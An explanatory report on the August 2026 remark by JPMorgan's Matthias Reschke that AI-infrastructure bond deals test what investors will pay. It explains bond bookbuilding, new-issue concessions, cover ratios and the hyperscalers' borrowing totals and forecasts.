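# JPMorgan's August 2026 view that each AI bond deal tests what investors will pay

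## How is a company bond sold, and what does its price reveal?

On 27 August 2026 Matthias Reschke, JPMorgan's head of investment-grade finance in Europe, told Bloomberg TV that the bond market was still finding the price at which investors would buy the debt of companies building AI infrastructure, meaning data centers and the chips inside them. He did not doubt that the bonds would sell, but how much the borrowers would have to pay was still uncertain. That cost is set in a sale that usually takes less than a day and follows a fairly fixed routine.

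A bond is a loan that investors can trade. The company promises to pay interest, called the coupon, and to return the principal on a set date, the maturity. Bondholders get nothing extra if the company thrives, but they rank ahead of shareholders if it goes bankrupt. Most coupons are fixed while bond prices change, so investors compare bonds by yield, the annual return to someone who buys at today's price and holds to maturity. When the price falls, the yield rises, because a new buyer pays less for the same payments. *What Are Corporate Bonds?*, a bulletin from the SEC, the US securities regulator, gives the example of a ten-year bond with a 4% coupon, which yields 4% at its face value of $1,000 and 5.31% at $900.

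Part of a company bond's yield has little to do with the company, because governments pay to borrow too. The spread is the difference between the bond's yield and the yield on a government bond of similar maturity. Investors measure spreads in basis points, which are hundredths of a percentage point. If a US government bond (a Treasury) yields 5% and the company's bond yields 6.12%, the spread is 112 basis points.

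Much of the spread pays investors for the risk of default, which rating agencies grade. Bonds rated BBB-/Baa3 or higher are investment grade, which many insurers and pension funds require. Anything lower is high-yield, or junk. The main borrowers in this report are the hyperscalers, the largest cloud and data-center companies. Murugaboopathy (2026), reporting for Reuters, counts five: Alphabet, Amazon, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle. All five are investment grade, though Oracle's Baa2 rating was only two rungs above junk in March (Fortune, 2026). The hyperscaler premium is the gap between the spread on hyperscaler bonds and the spread on other investment-grade company bonds.

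### From price talk to first trade

The company starts by choosing its banks. *Syndicate Structure, Primary Allocations, and Secondary Market Outcomes in Corporate Bond Offerings* (Bessembinder, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020) describes a syndicate in which bookrunners handle the orders and co-managers do less. Before the sale, the company and its banks negotiate a rough size, a price range and the fee, which is a percentage of the amount raised. A large deal usually has several tranches, each with its own maturity and price. In August 2026, six banks offered as many as ten tranches of Alphabet bonds, according to a Bloomberg report carried by Advisor Perspectives.

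On the morning of the sale, the banks announce initial price talk, the first spread they suggest to investors. Orders arrive within hours and make up the order book. Investors can still shrink or cancel their orders when the terms change, so the banks propose a lower spread and see which investors stay. *Raising Bond Capital in Segmented Markets* (Siani 2022) describes four such rounds in one day. Once the banks judge that a further cut would lose too many orders, they consult the company, fix the final spread and share out the bonds.

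*Demand Elasticity in the Primary Market for Corporate Bonds* (Hotchkiss, Wang and Zhao, 2026) covers 2,955 investment-grade dollar bonds sold between October 2019 and December 2023. The spread first proposed to investors, known as initial price talk, averaged 159 basis points, and the final spread averaged 134. Orders peaked at 4.4 times the amount on offer, then fell 18.6% as the spread narrowed. The paper estimates that each basis point of tightening reduced orders by about 0.8%.

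Banks use a good deal of judgment in deciding how to divide the bonds among investors. ICMA's *Pre‑sounding, bookbuilding and allocations* (2018), a handbook chapter from a bond-market trade body on European practice, describes how banks first "scrub" the order book by removing duplicates and discounting orders that look padded. They may then favor long-term holders over investors known for reselling at once. Trading in the secondary market, where investors buy and sell bonds already issued, begins almost immediately. Siani found that buyers resell about 20% of the average new bond within days, and most of the rest hardly trades again.

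Banks mostly set price talk wider than they expect a bond to price. In *Is Initial Price Talk a genuine price discovery tool?*, M&G fund manager Charles de Quinsonas examined more than 1,100 dollar bonds sold in 2023. Only ten priced at talk, and the rest priced tighter. Bonds from investment-grade companies in developed markets priced a median 25 basis points tighter, even though many of these companies have plenty of existing bonds to price from. De Quinsonas compared this to marketing a house far below its value to attract buyers who would otherwise not bother.

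*Lifting the veil* (Wang, 2021) found that the price changes made during a sale reduce the banks' pricing errors, so investors' orders do carry information. It also found that banks start with a wider spread when they are less certain of demand. A drop of 25 basis points from the initial spread to the final one is therefore roughly normal, and a deal with no drop is unusual.

### Concession, cover and later trading

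The new-issue concession is the extra yield a new bond offers over the same company's existing bonds of similar maturity. It is the closest measure of what the company had to pay that day to get buyers to take more of its debt. M&G (2024) gives 5 to 15 basis points as the usual range, with 30 possible when the market is weak or supply is heavy. Concessions can also be negative. BNY's *IG issuance shatters record as investors focus on quality* gives a better benchmark for 2026, an average concession of just 2.95 basis points on US investment-grade deals in the first half of the year.

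The comparison bond is the weak point in measuring the concession. A company may have nothing outstanding at 40 years, so somebody has to estimate where such a bond would trade. Worse, if investors expect a big sale and sell the company's existing debt ahead of it, the spread on that debt widens before the deal arrives. The concession then looks small, even though the company still pays for the earlier widening. Academic figures need separate treatment because they often measure something else. Siani measures the difference between a bond's spread at issue and its spread by the end of the first day after issue. That difference averages 8 basis points, rising to 30 in the COVID-19 crisis and 55 in the financial crisis of 2008–2009.

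Headlines tend to report the cover ratio, which is orders divided by the amount of bonds sold. It is easy to misread because orders can fall before the sale closes. When Amazon sold $25 billion of bonds in July 2026, Fortune (2026) reported orders of 2.5 times the bonds on offer, while GlobalCapital's *The hyperscaler hype could be fading* reported 1.6 times. The first ratio matches the $62 billion peak in orders, and the second matches the almost $41 billion that remained after the banks tightened the price. Anyone comparing two deals has to check that both ratios come from the same stage of the sale.

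A fund might also order more than it wants, according to ICMA, because it expects the banks to cut its order back or hopes to "flip" part of its allotment for a quick gain. News of a big order book encourages more inflated orders. ICMA warns that an inflated book can mislead a company into pushing for a tighter price than the market can absorb, after which the bonds trade badly. Something like this seems to have happened to the oil company Saudi Aramco. GlobalCapital's *Order inflation takes blame for Aramco bond slide* reports that orders for Aramco's $12 billion bond reached $100 billion at one point, and that the bond then fell below its issue price.

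A low price is enough to fill a bond's order book, even if every order is sincere. In April 2020, when the pandemic had shut its stores, the retailer Nordstrom drew $6 billion of orders for a $600 million bond. The bond paid 8.75%, Nordstrom's highest bond yield since before the 2008 crisis, and its spread fell by more than 100 basis points within the first day of trading. Siani takes this as a sign that the banks had priced the bond too cheaply.

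Nordstrom's deal fit a wider pattern. Hotchkiss and colleagues found that order books across the market were exceptionally large during the COVID-19 crisis, when companies were selling bonds at the steepest discounts. They argue that demand had become so fragile that losing a few orders could have sharply lowered the price, so banks offered bigger discounts to attract spare orders. Siani puts more weight on banks favoring investors over the companies that hire them, and points out that banks run smaller books when they sell their own bonds. Both accounts may well be partly right. Under either, a deal covered four times at a concession of 20 basis points is not obviously stronger than a deal covered twice at zero.

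Deal size also makes the ratio harder to interpret. The average bond in the Hotchkiss sample raised $859 million, and its book peaked at $3.4 billion. Amazon's supposedly thin final book was twelve times that size. Hotchkiss and colleagues also found that demand for larger offerings responds less to each extra basis point, which they attribute to the number of investors a large deal needs and how slowly money moves. Many investors also have an issuer limit, which caps how much of their portfolio they may lend to one company, so a fund that has reached its limit cannot buy more at any spread.

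Traders also watch attrition, the share of orders that investors withdraw as the price tightens. GlobalCapital's *Don't fear attrition, watch the spread* makes a good case for not worrying about it much, since heavy attrition may only mean that the starting price was far too cheap. AstraZeneca lost 44% of its orders on a €2.55 billion deal in August 2026 and still had ample demand. PKO Bank Polski lost only 28% but had to cut its deal from €750 million to €500 million because its order book had been small from the start.

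GlobalCapital prefers to judge a deal by how the bonds trade afterwards. That is sensible, since secondary buyers and sellers commit real money rather than place orders they can withdraw. But banks aim for the bond to trade slightly above its issue price, so a small early gain is expected, while a large one means the company paid more interest than it needed to. Banks also support the price of weak deals. Bessembinder and colleagues found that when a syndicate expects weak demand, it often allots more bonds than the company is issuing, then buys the excess back in the market. In such deals, the median net purchase over the first two days was $18 million. That buying may partly explain a calm first day, so comparing the bond with similar ones over a few weeks is a fairer test.

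### A worked example

A hypothetical company's existing bonds trade at a spread of 100 basis points. Its banks first propose a spread of 130 on a new $5 billion bond, then price it at 112. The concession, which is the extra spread over the existing bonds, shrinks during the day from 30 basis points to 12. The final concession costs the company 0.12% of $5 billion, or $6 million a year, for as long as the bond is outstanding. The full spread of 112 basis points costs $56 million a year.

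For the investor the number to know is duration, which measures how far a bond's price moves when its yield does. FINRA's *Brush Up on Bonds*, a guide from the US brokerage industry's self-regulator, gives the rule of thumb: with a duration of 10, a rise of one percentage point in yield takes about 10% off the price. Suppose the new bond has a duration of 14, which is about right for a 30-year bond yielding between 5.5% and 6%. If its spread then widens by 10 basis points, from 112 to 122, while government yields stay put, the loss is

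14 × 0.10% = 1.4%

or about $70 million across the whole issue. At 12 basis points a year, the concession would need almost twelve years to earn that back. Buyers of long bonds therefore have good reason to care more about where spreads are heading than about the last few basis points of concession.

The same arithmetic explains why flippers buy new bonds. If the new bond's spread narrows from 112 to 100 basis points to match the old bonds, its price rises by about 14 × 0.12%, or 1.7%, possibly within a day. The concession also gives buyers some protection. If the old bonds' spread widened from 100 to 110 and the new bond traded level with them, someone who bought at 112 would still be slightly ahead.

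### Three ways borrowing gets dearer

A rise in government yields makes new debt more expensive for every borrower, so it doesn't show what investors think of AI. GlobalCapital estimated in its piece on attrition that ten-year yields had risen by 85 basis points in the US and 100 in the UK since the American attack on Iran on 28 February 2026. Over the same months, the cost of insuring European company debt against default, which is closely related to the spread, had jumped and then returned to its prewar level. On $5 billion of new debt, an extra 85 basis points adds $42.5 million a year in interest, seven times the concession in the example.

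The company's own spread can also rise, which means investors want more compensation to hold any of its debt, even when it isn't selling new bonds. If the spread on the old bonds in the example rose from 100 to 120 basis points, a new bond with the same concession would price at 132 and cost the company another $10 million a year. Murugaboopathy reports such a rise for the hyperscalers and links it to the growing supply of their bonds.

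The concession can also rise while the spread on the old bonds stays the same. Pricing the new bond at 130 basis points instead of 112 would add $9 million a year in interest. This extra cost comes from selling a lot of debt at once, and it may be gone by the next sale.

The wider spread may also last. If the new bond keeps trading at 130 basis points, holders of the old bonds have little reason to accept 100. They sell them and buy the new one, the old spread rises towards 130, and the next deal starts from there. Even with no concession, that deal could cost the company 18 basis points more than the original one at 112.

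## What exactly did JPMorgan say, and on whose behalf?

Reschke expected banks to keep testing the prices at which investors would buy AI debt, and was sure they would find one. He called the premium on hyperscaler bonds substantial. His exact words are hard to establish because the written accounts come from Russian and Chinese outlets that translated the interview.

The fullest account is *Долговой бум ИИ проверяет инвесторов на терпимость* (2026), a dispatch from the Russian financial news agency Prime (ПРАЙМ). In it, Reschke called the rise in premiums a clear signal. He expected some of the supply of AI bonds to move to Europe, and he saw activity in neighboring sectors, such as the utilities that power data centers. He also said that JPMorgan is one of the banks that have run most of the hyperscalers' deals in European currencies.

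The accounts disagree about whether Reschke gave a figure for the premium. ПРАЙМ reports about 55 basis points over other US company debt as background, and attributes to Reschke only the description of the premium as substantial. 东方财富网's *摩根大通：AI巨头发债考验投资者承受力* (2026), a news flash on the Chinese financial site East Money, attributes the figure to him as well. But according to Darth Sahara (2026), in *JPMorgan*, an article for the Russian technology site iXBT, Reschke named no companies, volumes, maturities or yields. That article relies on a summary site, so it is weak evidence on its own. All three accounts would fit if Bloomberg supplied the figure, perhaps in a question or on screen, and Reschke agreed that it was a lot. That is a guess, but it is safer to treat the 55 basis points as Bloomberg's number than as JPMorgan's, especially as other measures of the premium differ. On a $25 billion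 sale, it would come to $137.5 million a year in extra interest.

The outlets also differ on whose confidence he was expressing. In the Chinese version, the market isn't worried about selling the bonds. ПРАЙМ, the only outlet to quote him in full sentences, has him speaking for the bankers who look for the price. ПРАЙМ's version is the more modest claim, since it covers only the bankers' confidence that they can place a bond, not what the whole market believes.

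What the remark about Europe predicted was already largely under way by late August. Aviva Investors (2026) put hyperscaler bond sales at roughly $170 billion by 26 June, with more than a third in currencies other than the dollar. Morningstar's *How Amazon and Alphabet Are Borrowing Billions in Europe for AI* reports that Amazon's €14.5 billion sale in March set a record for the euro corporate bond market. On the day of the interview, Alphabet's law firm, Cleary Gottlieb, announced the company's first Australian-dollar bonds in *Alphabet in Inaugural A$5.5 Billion AUD-Denominated Bonds Offering* (2026).

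Borrowing abroad makes the price harder to know in advance, because a bank pricing a company's first bond in a currency has no earlier bonds from that company in that currency to compare it with. ПРАЙМ, citing Bloomberg data, reports that hyperscalers had raised more than $220 billion in seven currencies so far in 2026, and that in many smaller markets a single deal made the issuer the largest non-financial borrower.

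JPMorgan's analysts had counted utilities as AI borrowers since at least October 2025. Bloomberg's *At $1.2 Trillion, More High-Grade Debt Now Tied to AI Than Banks* (2025) describes a list of 75 companies that the analysts considered closely tied to AI, including the power company Duke Energy. A utility that builds for data centers borrows in its own name, so totals for the five hyperscalers exclude that debt. A fund that has reached its issuer limit on Alphabet can still lend to Duke, though this may not spread its risk very far if both loans depend on the same data centers being busy.

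### Three claims in one remark

Reschke's remark contains three claims that need different evidence: the deals can be sold, nobody knows the price beforehand, and each sale reveals part of it.

The claim that the deals can be sold is almost impossible to refute if taken literally, because most solvent companies can sell bonds if they offer enough yield. Nordstrom did so with its stores shut. The claim is only informative if it means that the bonds will sell at a yield the company is willing to pay. A hyperscaler canceling a sale or cutting its size for lack of orders, as PKO Bank Polski did, would then be evidence against it. It would be even more worrying if a wider spread brought in no extra orders, because that would suggest that buyers couldn't take on more of the debt, not that they were holding out for better terms.

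One sale in late July came fairly close to the limit of what investors would accept. A firm linked to the asset manager BlackRock sold $12.5 billion of bonds tied to a Meta data center in Texas. Advisor Perspectives reports that early demand was lackluster and that the bonds priced at the level first proposed to investors.

A quiet retreat from the bond market would be harder to spot, because a company that dislikes the price can raise money another way, or build less, without announcing a bond. Alphabet has alternatives, having issued nearly $85 billion of shares about two months before its August bond sale. A run of successful deals therefore leaves out any that companies considered and dropped.

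Reschke's claim that nobody knows the price beforehand is true of any bond to some extent, so it is interesting only if AI deals are less predictable than most. Alphabet's August sale gives an idea of the range. According to Advisor Perspectives, initial discussions involved as much as 40 basis points over Alphabet's existing debt. Across $25 billion, that would come to $100 million a year.

Much of the uncertainty seems to come from future supply. A fund deciding whether to buy today has to guess how many more bonds are coming, since a large supply would widen spreads and leave it with a loss. In *Big tech, big debt*, a post on the European Central Bank's blog, Duquerroy, Furtuna and colleagues (2026) point out that investors may refuse the current spread if they expect a higher one later. Companies haven't made future supply easy to predict. Baird-Remba (2026) reports in *AI bond deluge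 tests credit market's appetite* that credit strategists complain that AI borrowers signal their plans poorly.

The claim would look wrong if final spreads were consistently within a few basis points of the spreads on the company's existing bonds plus a normal concession. Secondary-market trading would then already have established the price, and the sale would only have confirmed it.

The claim that each sale reveals part of the price is the furthest from Reschke's reported words. He spoke of continued testing, and 东方财富网 adds that issue prices would become an important gauge of investor demand. Evidence against the claim would include prices that reverse within days, or similar deals a few weeks apart whose prices have no visible relation to each other.

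Recent bond sales already complicate JPMorgan's view. SpaceX, which became an AI company by acquiring xAI, sold $25 billion of bonds just after its stock market debut. By mid-July those bonds were trading at levels comparable to junk, according to Ma (2026), in *The AI boom is increasingly built on debt*. The price set in the sale did not last long, though technology stocks also fell in the meantime. Ma also quotes a Bank of America note predicting that Amazon's July sale would add to the uncertainty about future supply. A sale can show what investors will pay today and still make the next price harder to predict, because investors learn that the company needed more money than they had thought.

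### The strategists' explanation in July

JPMorgan's credit strategists, who write research for investors, had discussed much of this six weeks before the interview. In a note that Ma dates to Tuesday 14 July, they attributed the wider hyperscaler spreads to investors "trying to rationally price in an accelerating pace of issuance". In the rest of the sentence, which appears in *Hyperscalers Have $1.7T Debt Capacity for AI* (2026), an account of JPMorgan research by the Indian news agency ANI, they rejected the alternative explanation that insurers had already reached their issuer limits.

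This goes further than anything in the reports of Reschke's interview because it includes a cause, which a higher yield should fix. The strategists estimated that hyperscalers could issue about $1.7 trillion more before investors became much more worried about concentration. They also said investors had become more aggressive in dictating prices and terms.

One piece of their evidence is quite good. Securitized data-center debt, which gives investors a claim on the income from particular assets, had held up better than AI companies' bonds. If investors had lost faith in data centers altogether, both should have done badly. Duquerroy and colleagues found similar evidence in Europe, where spreads on hyperscalers' euro bonds rose on news of higher AI spending and more issuance, while other companies' spreads stayed stable.

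But weaker finances could produce much the same pattern. J.P. Morgan Asset Management, the part of the group that invests clients' money, published an article on 5 August linking technology spreads to free cash flow, the cash a company has left after its running costs and investment. Spending more on data centers reduces that cash and also means issuing more bonds, so spreads would widen at the same times under either explanation. A useful test would be a company that sharply raised its AI spending and funded it entirely by issuing new shares. If its bond spread still widened, bond issuance could not be the main reason. Until someone finds such a case, "rationally" in the strategists' note is more of a judgment than a finding.

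### Buyers under the same roof

Headlines tend to use "JPMorgan" for people who do different jobs. Bloomberg's *AI's $5 Trillion Cost Needs Every Debt Market, JPMorgan Says* (2025) reports the views of the bank's strategists, while Bloomberg Intelligence's *JPMorgan Is Wary of Another Big Leap in AI-Related Spending* reports those of Stephanie Doyle, a portfolio manager who buys bonds. Reschke arranges bond sales for the companies that borrow.

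After the dotcom crash, New York's attorney general, Eliot Spitzer, exposed emails in which research analysts disparaged companies they were promoting in public. GlobalCapital's *Not all bankers get fed at the AI deal feast* describes how the resulting settlement transformed the relationship between analysts and investment bankers. Because of the separation between the two roles, agreement between Reschke and the strategists isn't simply the same opinion repeated. But they share an employer, and Reschke may well have read the note.

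Jordan Jackson and Jesse Liu of J.P. Morgan Asset Management were more cautious than he was. In their 5 August article, they expected "indigestion" but not a credit crisis, and wrote that dollar demand alone could not comfortably absorb the coming supply. Hyperscaler deals had averaged cover ratios of 3.5 to 4.5 in the first half of 2026, but the first surprise deal of the second half had a ratio of 1.4. They did not name the deal, but it was presumably Amazon's July sale, for which GlobalCapital reported a ratio of 1.6.

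Doyle told Bloomberg Intelligence that the issuance was an opportunity, but that another rise in AI spending as fast as the one from 2025 to 2026 would be a bit of a "red flag" for her. Andreas Michalitsianos, who manages the group's Global Corporate Bond fund, sounded more enthusiastic. He sees more opportunity in these bonds than most investors realize, according to *How to invest in the swathe of AI-related debt* (Hawker, 2026).

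These managers have their own interests, since a wide spread on a new bond is good for a fund with cash to invest and bad for one that bought last month. None of them suggested that the bonds would fail to sell, which gives Reschke some support from buyers. They disagree with him about how comfortably the market can absorb the supply.

### What the bank earns and what it knows

JPMorgan makes money when these deals happen. Cleary Gottlieb's *Alphabet in $25 Billion USD-Denominated Bonds Offering* (2026) names it as one of six banks representing the underwriters on Alphabet's $25 billion sale, which was announced exactly three weeks before the interview. Cleary Gottlieb's *Alphabet in Record Inaugural £5.5 Billion and CHF 3.055 Billion Bonds Issuances* also lists JPMorgan among the banks on Alphabet's Swiss franc bonds earlier in the year, which fits Reschke's remark about European currencies.

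JPMorgan's investment banking fees reached $3.3 billion in the second quarter of 2026, up 30% and the highest since 2021, according to The Next Web's *Wall Street just had its best investment banking quarter in years*. That total covers far more than AI bonds. ION Analytics' *Global IB fees hit five-year record despite geopolitical conflicts* ranks JPMorgan first by bond fees in the first five months of the year. Technology companies paid 18% of the $7.5 billion in bond fees that ION counted across all banks, or about $1.35 billion.

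A wider spread does not reduce the bank's percentage fee, but JPMorgan earns nothing if Alphabet decides not to borrow. A banker therefore risks little by admitting that the price is rising, and rather more by suggesting that the bonds might not sell. Talk of a substantial premium may even help sales, since buyers receive it. Reschke's confidence that the deals will get done deserves less weight, at least until there is evidence from someone with less at stake. His uncertainty about the price is more credible, although it also partly serves his interest, because a company that can't work out the price by itself has more reason to hire six banks.

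His position also gives him knowledge that outsiders lack. The banks running a sale see who ordered, how much, and at what spread each investor dropped out. Reschke still expected to have to test the price, even though his team has some of the best data available. He shared none of that data in the interview, as far as the published accounts show. JPMorgan had also declined to comment to Bloomberg on Alphabet's sale while it was under way.

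People outside the bank who earned no underwriting fees had reached similar views. TwentyFour Asset Management's *Can the bond market digest AI hyperscaler supply?* called the borrowing "an interesting test for the bond markets" after Amazon's July sale. Tony Trzcinka, a portfolio manager at Impax Asset Management, told Bloomberg before Alphabet's deal that weaker demand meant higher concessions. Both firms buy bonds, so they would benefit from better terms. The central bank staff who wrote on the ECB's blog have no such stake. Four days after the interview, they reported that cover ratios on hyperscalers' euro bonds had begun to slip, while those of euro-area companies had barely changed.

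## Why were AI companies borrowing so much by August 2026?

Until recently, hyperscalers had little debt. In the early years of the AI boom, they paid for data centers with the cash their businesses produced, but by 2026 construction was using nearly all of that cash. According to J.P. Morgan Asset Management, the five companies sold $17 billion of bonds in 2024, $109 billion in 2025 and $194 billion in the first six months of 2026.

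Investors track the squeeze with free cash flow:

free cash flow = operating cash flow − capital spending

Operating cash flow is the money from customers minus wages, electricity, taxes and other running costs. Capital spending pays for things that last for years, such as buildings and servers. Profit looks better than free cash flow during a building boom because accountants spread the cost of a server over its working life when calculating profit, but subtract the whole cost from free cash flow when the company pays.

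Alphabet (2026) reported a net profit of $112.2 billion for the second quarter of 2026, but that included $99.0 billion of pre-tax gains on shares in other companies, most of which it still held. Its free cash flow was −$5.86 billion, because its capital spending of $44.92 billion exceeded the $39.07 billion in cash from its operations, according to BTW Media (2026). The Next Web's *Alphabet borrowed $25bn for AI. Even it had to pay up* (2026) reports that this was Alphabet's first negative free cash flow since its stock market debut in 2004.

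On its July results call, Alphabet (2026) raised its capital spending plan for the year from $180–190 billion to $195–205 billion. Analysts had expected about $187 billion, according to Axios' *What worried investors about Alphabet* (2026). Alphabet had spent $80.6 billion by the end of June, which left at least $114 billion for the second half. If operations brought in another $84.9 billion, as they had in the first half, that cash would fall about $30–40 billion short of the planned spending.

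*Alphabet’s Google Cloud revenue doubles to $31 billion* (Gerut, 2026) reports that Alphabet had record capital spending of $51.4 billion and free cash flow of −$9.1 billion in the third quarter. To meet its plan, Alphabet still had to spend $63 billion to $73 billion in the fourth quarter, according to *Alphabet's free cash flow drops to negative $9.1bn despite $26.2bn profit* (Rijo, 2026).

### Borrowing ahead of the bills

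The shortfall doesn't explain all of Alphabet's borrowing. Over the first half of 2026 as a whole, its free cash flow was still positive, at $4.3 billion, yet it raised $56.2 billion of debt. It also received $49.6 billion from selling shares. (The share sale's headline size of nearly $85 billion includes stock that Alphabet planned to sell gradually.)

Much of the money went to acquisitions and investments. Alphabet spent $33.7 billion on acquisitions, mainly the security company Wiz, and $22.1 billion on stakes in private companies, which together almost exactly equal the amount it borrowed. It also finished June with $25 billion more cash than it had in January.

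Alphabet pools its cash, so the bond money can't be assigned to Wiz rather than to data centers. Compared with the first half of 2025, capital spending rose by $41 billion, about twice the $21 billion rise in operating cash flow. Without the extra capital spending, Alphabet could have covered most of its acquisitions and stakes from its own cash. It had already stopped share buybacks, which cost $28.3 billion in the first half of 2025.

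Alphabet was borrowing by choice, at least for now, since it could also have drawn on savings. At the end of June, it held $242.5 billion in cash and marketable securities and had $98.2 billion in long-term debt. Its finance chief, Anat Ashkenazi, told analysts that the company looks first to operating cash, then to debt, and then to equity, and aims to keep a strong balance sheet.

Alphabet had good reason to expect larger bills. Ashkenazi said capital spending would rise "significantly" in 2027. The company had committed to pay $707 billion under long-term contracts, mostly for chips, components and other supplies. That is nearly four years of operating cash flow at the recent rate. It also hadn't yet paid for $29.1 billion of the property and equipment on its books, up from $10.6 billion a year earlier.

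The argument for spending this much is that customers are already waiting for the capacity. At the end of June, Google Cloud had $514 billion of signed contracts it had yet to deliver, and Alphabet expected to turn just over half of that into revenue within two years. Data centers have to be built before they bring in revenue, so even a profitable expansion can need a lot of outside money.

All five hyperscalers faced a similar squeeze on cash, though to different degrees. GlobalCapital's *Hyperscaler hybrids* (2026) puts their expected capital spending for 2026 at $775 billion, up from about $448 billion in 2025. Bank of America expected this spending to take up around 90% of their operating cash flow, up from 65%. Goldman Sachs figures reported by Murugaboopathy imply 96%.

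The group can have a little cash to spare, as it does at either percentage, and still borrow $200 billion or more, because Microsoft's spare cash can't pay for Oracle's data centers. By early June Amazon had sold $67.5 billion of bonds, Alphabet $51.9 billion, and Meta and Oracle $25 billion each, while Microsoft had sold none. Oracle planned to raise as much as $50 billion from bonds and shares in 2026, equal to its entire capital budget. The companies also have dividends, acquisitions and maturing debt to pay for.

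### Which total is right?

Published borrowing totals for 2026 seem to contradict each other. CTV News (2026), carrying a Reuters report, gives BNP Paribas's count of $220 billion by 10 August, almost eighteen times the $12.5 billion in the same period of 2025. The Next Web reports $194 billion for the first seven months, up nearly 80% on a year earlier.

The growth rates differ mainly because of a mistake about dates. The Next Web's numbers match the Reuters analysis that Murugaboopathy describes. That analysis compared 2026 up to 7 July with all of 2025, when the companies sold about $108 billion of bonds. Most of the 2025 bonds came late in the year, so comparing 2026 with the same months of 2025 gives a very large growth rate. The DESK's *BofA* (2025) reports a surge from early September.

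The dollar totals fit together quite well. The research firm CreditSights counted $169 billion by early June, according to GlobalCapital. Adding Amazon's $25 billion sale in July and Alphabet's $25 billion sale in August gives

169 + 25 + 25 = $219 billion

which is within rounding of BNP's figure. This assumes that the hyperscalers sold nothing else of any size in between. The same sum suggests that J.P. Morgan Asset Management's $194 billion for "the first six months" includes Amazon's July sale. Aviva Investors had the total at only about $170 billion on 26 June, so $170 billion is probably the better figure for the first half.

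Of the $169 billion in the CreditSights count, the companies raised $107 billion in dollars and $62 billion in euros, sterling, yen, Swiss francs and Canadian dollars. A count of dollar bonds alone would therefore be more than a third lower. Alphabet raised a larger share in foreign currencies than the group did. Its filing lists $20.0 billion of dollar bonds in the first half and $31.8 billion in other currencies.

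Other totals are larger because they count more borrowers or more kinds of funding. Axios' *Wall Street is raining unprecedented cash on the hyperscalers* (2026) gives a total of $255 billion for the five companies by early June, including share sales. That is close to CreditSights' bond total plus the announced size of Alphabet's share sale. Zawya (2026) reports a Morgan Stanley estimate of $236 billion for all AI-related debt worldwide by 31 May, and Goldman Sachs (2026) gives nearly $500 billion for a similarly broad category later in the year. These broader totals can include borrowing by chipmakers and data-center developers, as well as debt raised through separate vehicles.

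*After a nearly 1,000% surge, the AI debt orgy can’t last forever* (Ma, 2026) reports that S&P Global counted $225 billion of borrowing by hyperscalers and "related entities" such as Nvidia, up 973.7% from a year earlier. That growth rate implies about $21 billion the year before, well above BNP's $12.5 billion. Nvidia can't explain the difference, because it sold no bonds between 2021 and June 2026. The two counts might cover different currencies, but this is a guess.

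The figures for earlier years don't match either. Bank of America counted $28 billion in 2024 and $121 billion in 2025 up to mid-November. J.P. Morgan Asset Management counted $17 billion and $109 billion for the full years. Bank of America's 2025 figure is higher even though it stops six weeks early, so the two firms must be counting different debt. Both show borrowing at least quadrupling in 2025.

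### Forecasts that kept rising

In November 2025, Bank of America expected hyperscalers to sell roughly $100 billion of bonds in 2026. It had raised its forecast to $140 billion by March and later raised it to $175 billion (Tracy, 2026). The companies passed that figure in early July.

JPMorgan's strategists also raised their forecasts. They first predicted that technology, media and telecom companies would borrow about $400 billion in the investment-grade market in 2026, according to Treasury & Risk (2025). On 7 August they raised a later forecast from $450 billion to $540 billion, including $317 billion from hyperscalers. 金融界's *小摩：AI资本开支持续扩张 科技企业今年发债规模或达5400亿美元* (2026), published on a Chinese financial site, adds that they almost doubled their forecast for other technology companies, from $78 billion to $146 billion, largely because of Nvidia.

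The $317 billion may include about $85 billion of debt for individual data-center projects, though the Chinese wording is ambiguous. The project debt can't be separate, because adding it to the other two figures would give $548 billion, more than the forecast for the whole sector. If it all belongs to the hyperscalers, their ordinary bonds would come to $232 billion. BNP had already counted $220 billion by 10 August, and the strategists expected Meta to sell more bonds in the autumn. The numbers could still fit if JPMorgan was counting only dollar bonds.

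That ambiguity matters when comparing JPMorgan's forecast with the others. By late June hyperscalers had already sold more investment-grade debt than in all of 2025, according to Kitco's *Banks get creative and look further afield as AI-fueled debt soars* (2026). In September BNP Paribas's analysts predicted that AI debt would saturate the market and end a years-long rally in corporate bonds, as The Next Web's *BNP says AI borrowing will end the credit bull market* reports. The main forecasts for hyperscaler bonds were:

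| Forecaster | Reported by | For 2026 | For 2027 |
|---|---|---|---|
| BNP Paribas (June, September) | Kitco, The Next Web | $250 billion | about $400 billion |
| Goldman Sachs (July) | Murugaboopathy | about $250 billion | $400 billion |
| J.P. Morgan Asset Management (August) | J.P. Morgan Asset Management | $279 billion | $220–300 billion |
| JPMorgan's strategists (August) | 金融界 | $317 billion | no figure |

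Estimates of hyperscalers' bond sales in 2027 range from $220 billion to about $400 billion, a gap larger than their total sales in 2025. Part of the uncertainty is about Microsoft, which JPMorgan's strategists called the biggest unknown because it hadn't sold a bond since 2017.

### How unsold bonds affect today's price

Expected borrowing can lower the price of existing bonds before it happens. The hypothetical 30-year bond described earlier has a duration of 14 and a spread of 112 basis points. If investors are sure that new supply will push the spread to 122 basis points within a year, they expect the bond's price to fall by 1.4%, which is more than the 1.12% that a buyer earns over government bonds in that year.

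To earn 112 basis points after that loss, the buyer needs a spread today, *s*, that satisfies

*s* − 14 × (122 − *s*) = 112

The answer is about 121, so almost all of the widening happens as soon as investors expect the supply, and the sale itself should change little.

Now suppose investors see only a 50% chance of the extra borrowing. The same calculation gives a spread of about 117 basis points. After that, only the part of the news that investors hadn't expected moves the price. If the company announces the sale, the spread rises by about another 5 basis points and recent buyers lose money. If it rules the sale out, the spread falls back.

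Surprise bond sales also give funds little time to raise cash. A fund that knows a sale is coming can set aside interest payments and the proceeds of maturing bonds to pay for it. If it learns of a $25 billion deal only that morning, it may have to sell something else, and the company's older bonds are an obvious choice. After a few surprises, investors may well hold back cash or demand a wider spread on every deal, in case another follows.

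Investors learn much about future bond supply from companies' spending plans. John Servidea, JPMorgan's co-head of investment-grade debt capital markets, told Reuters in March that it was realistic to expect more borrowing, given companies' capital budgets and banks' forecasts. In July, news that Alphabet had raised its budget helped set off a selloff in technology bonds, two weeks before Alphabet sold bonds. Some sellers may have been worried about Alphabet's finances rather than supply.

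JPMorgan's strategists still thought supply was the bigger worry. They estimated that the market had to absorb about $75 billion of additional bonds in June and July, and that spreads on some hyperscaler bonds widened by around 15 basis points before partly recovering. The $75 billion matches the total sold by Nvidia, SpaceX and Amazon, at $25 billion each. Only Amazon is a hyperscaler, so Nvidia and SpaceX seem to have been competing with hyperscalers for the same investors' money. The strategists expected prices to stay volatile while the timing of future deals remained unclear.

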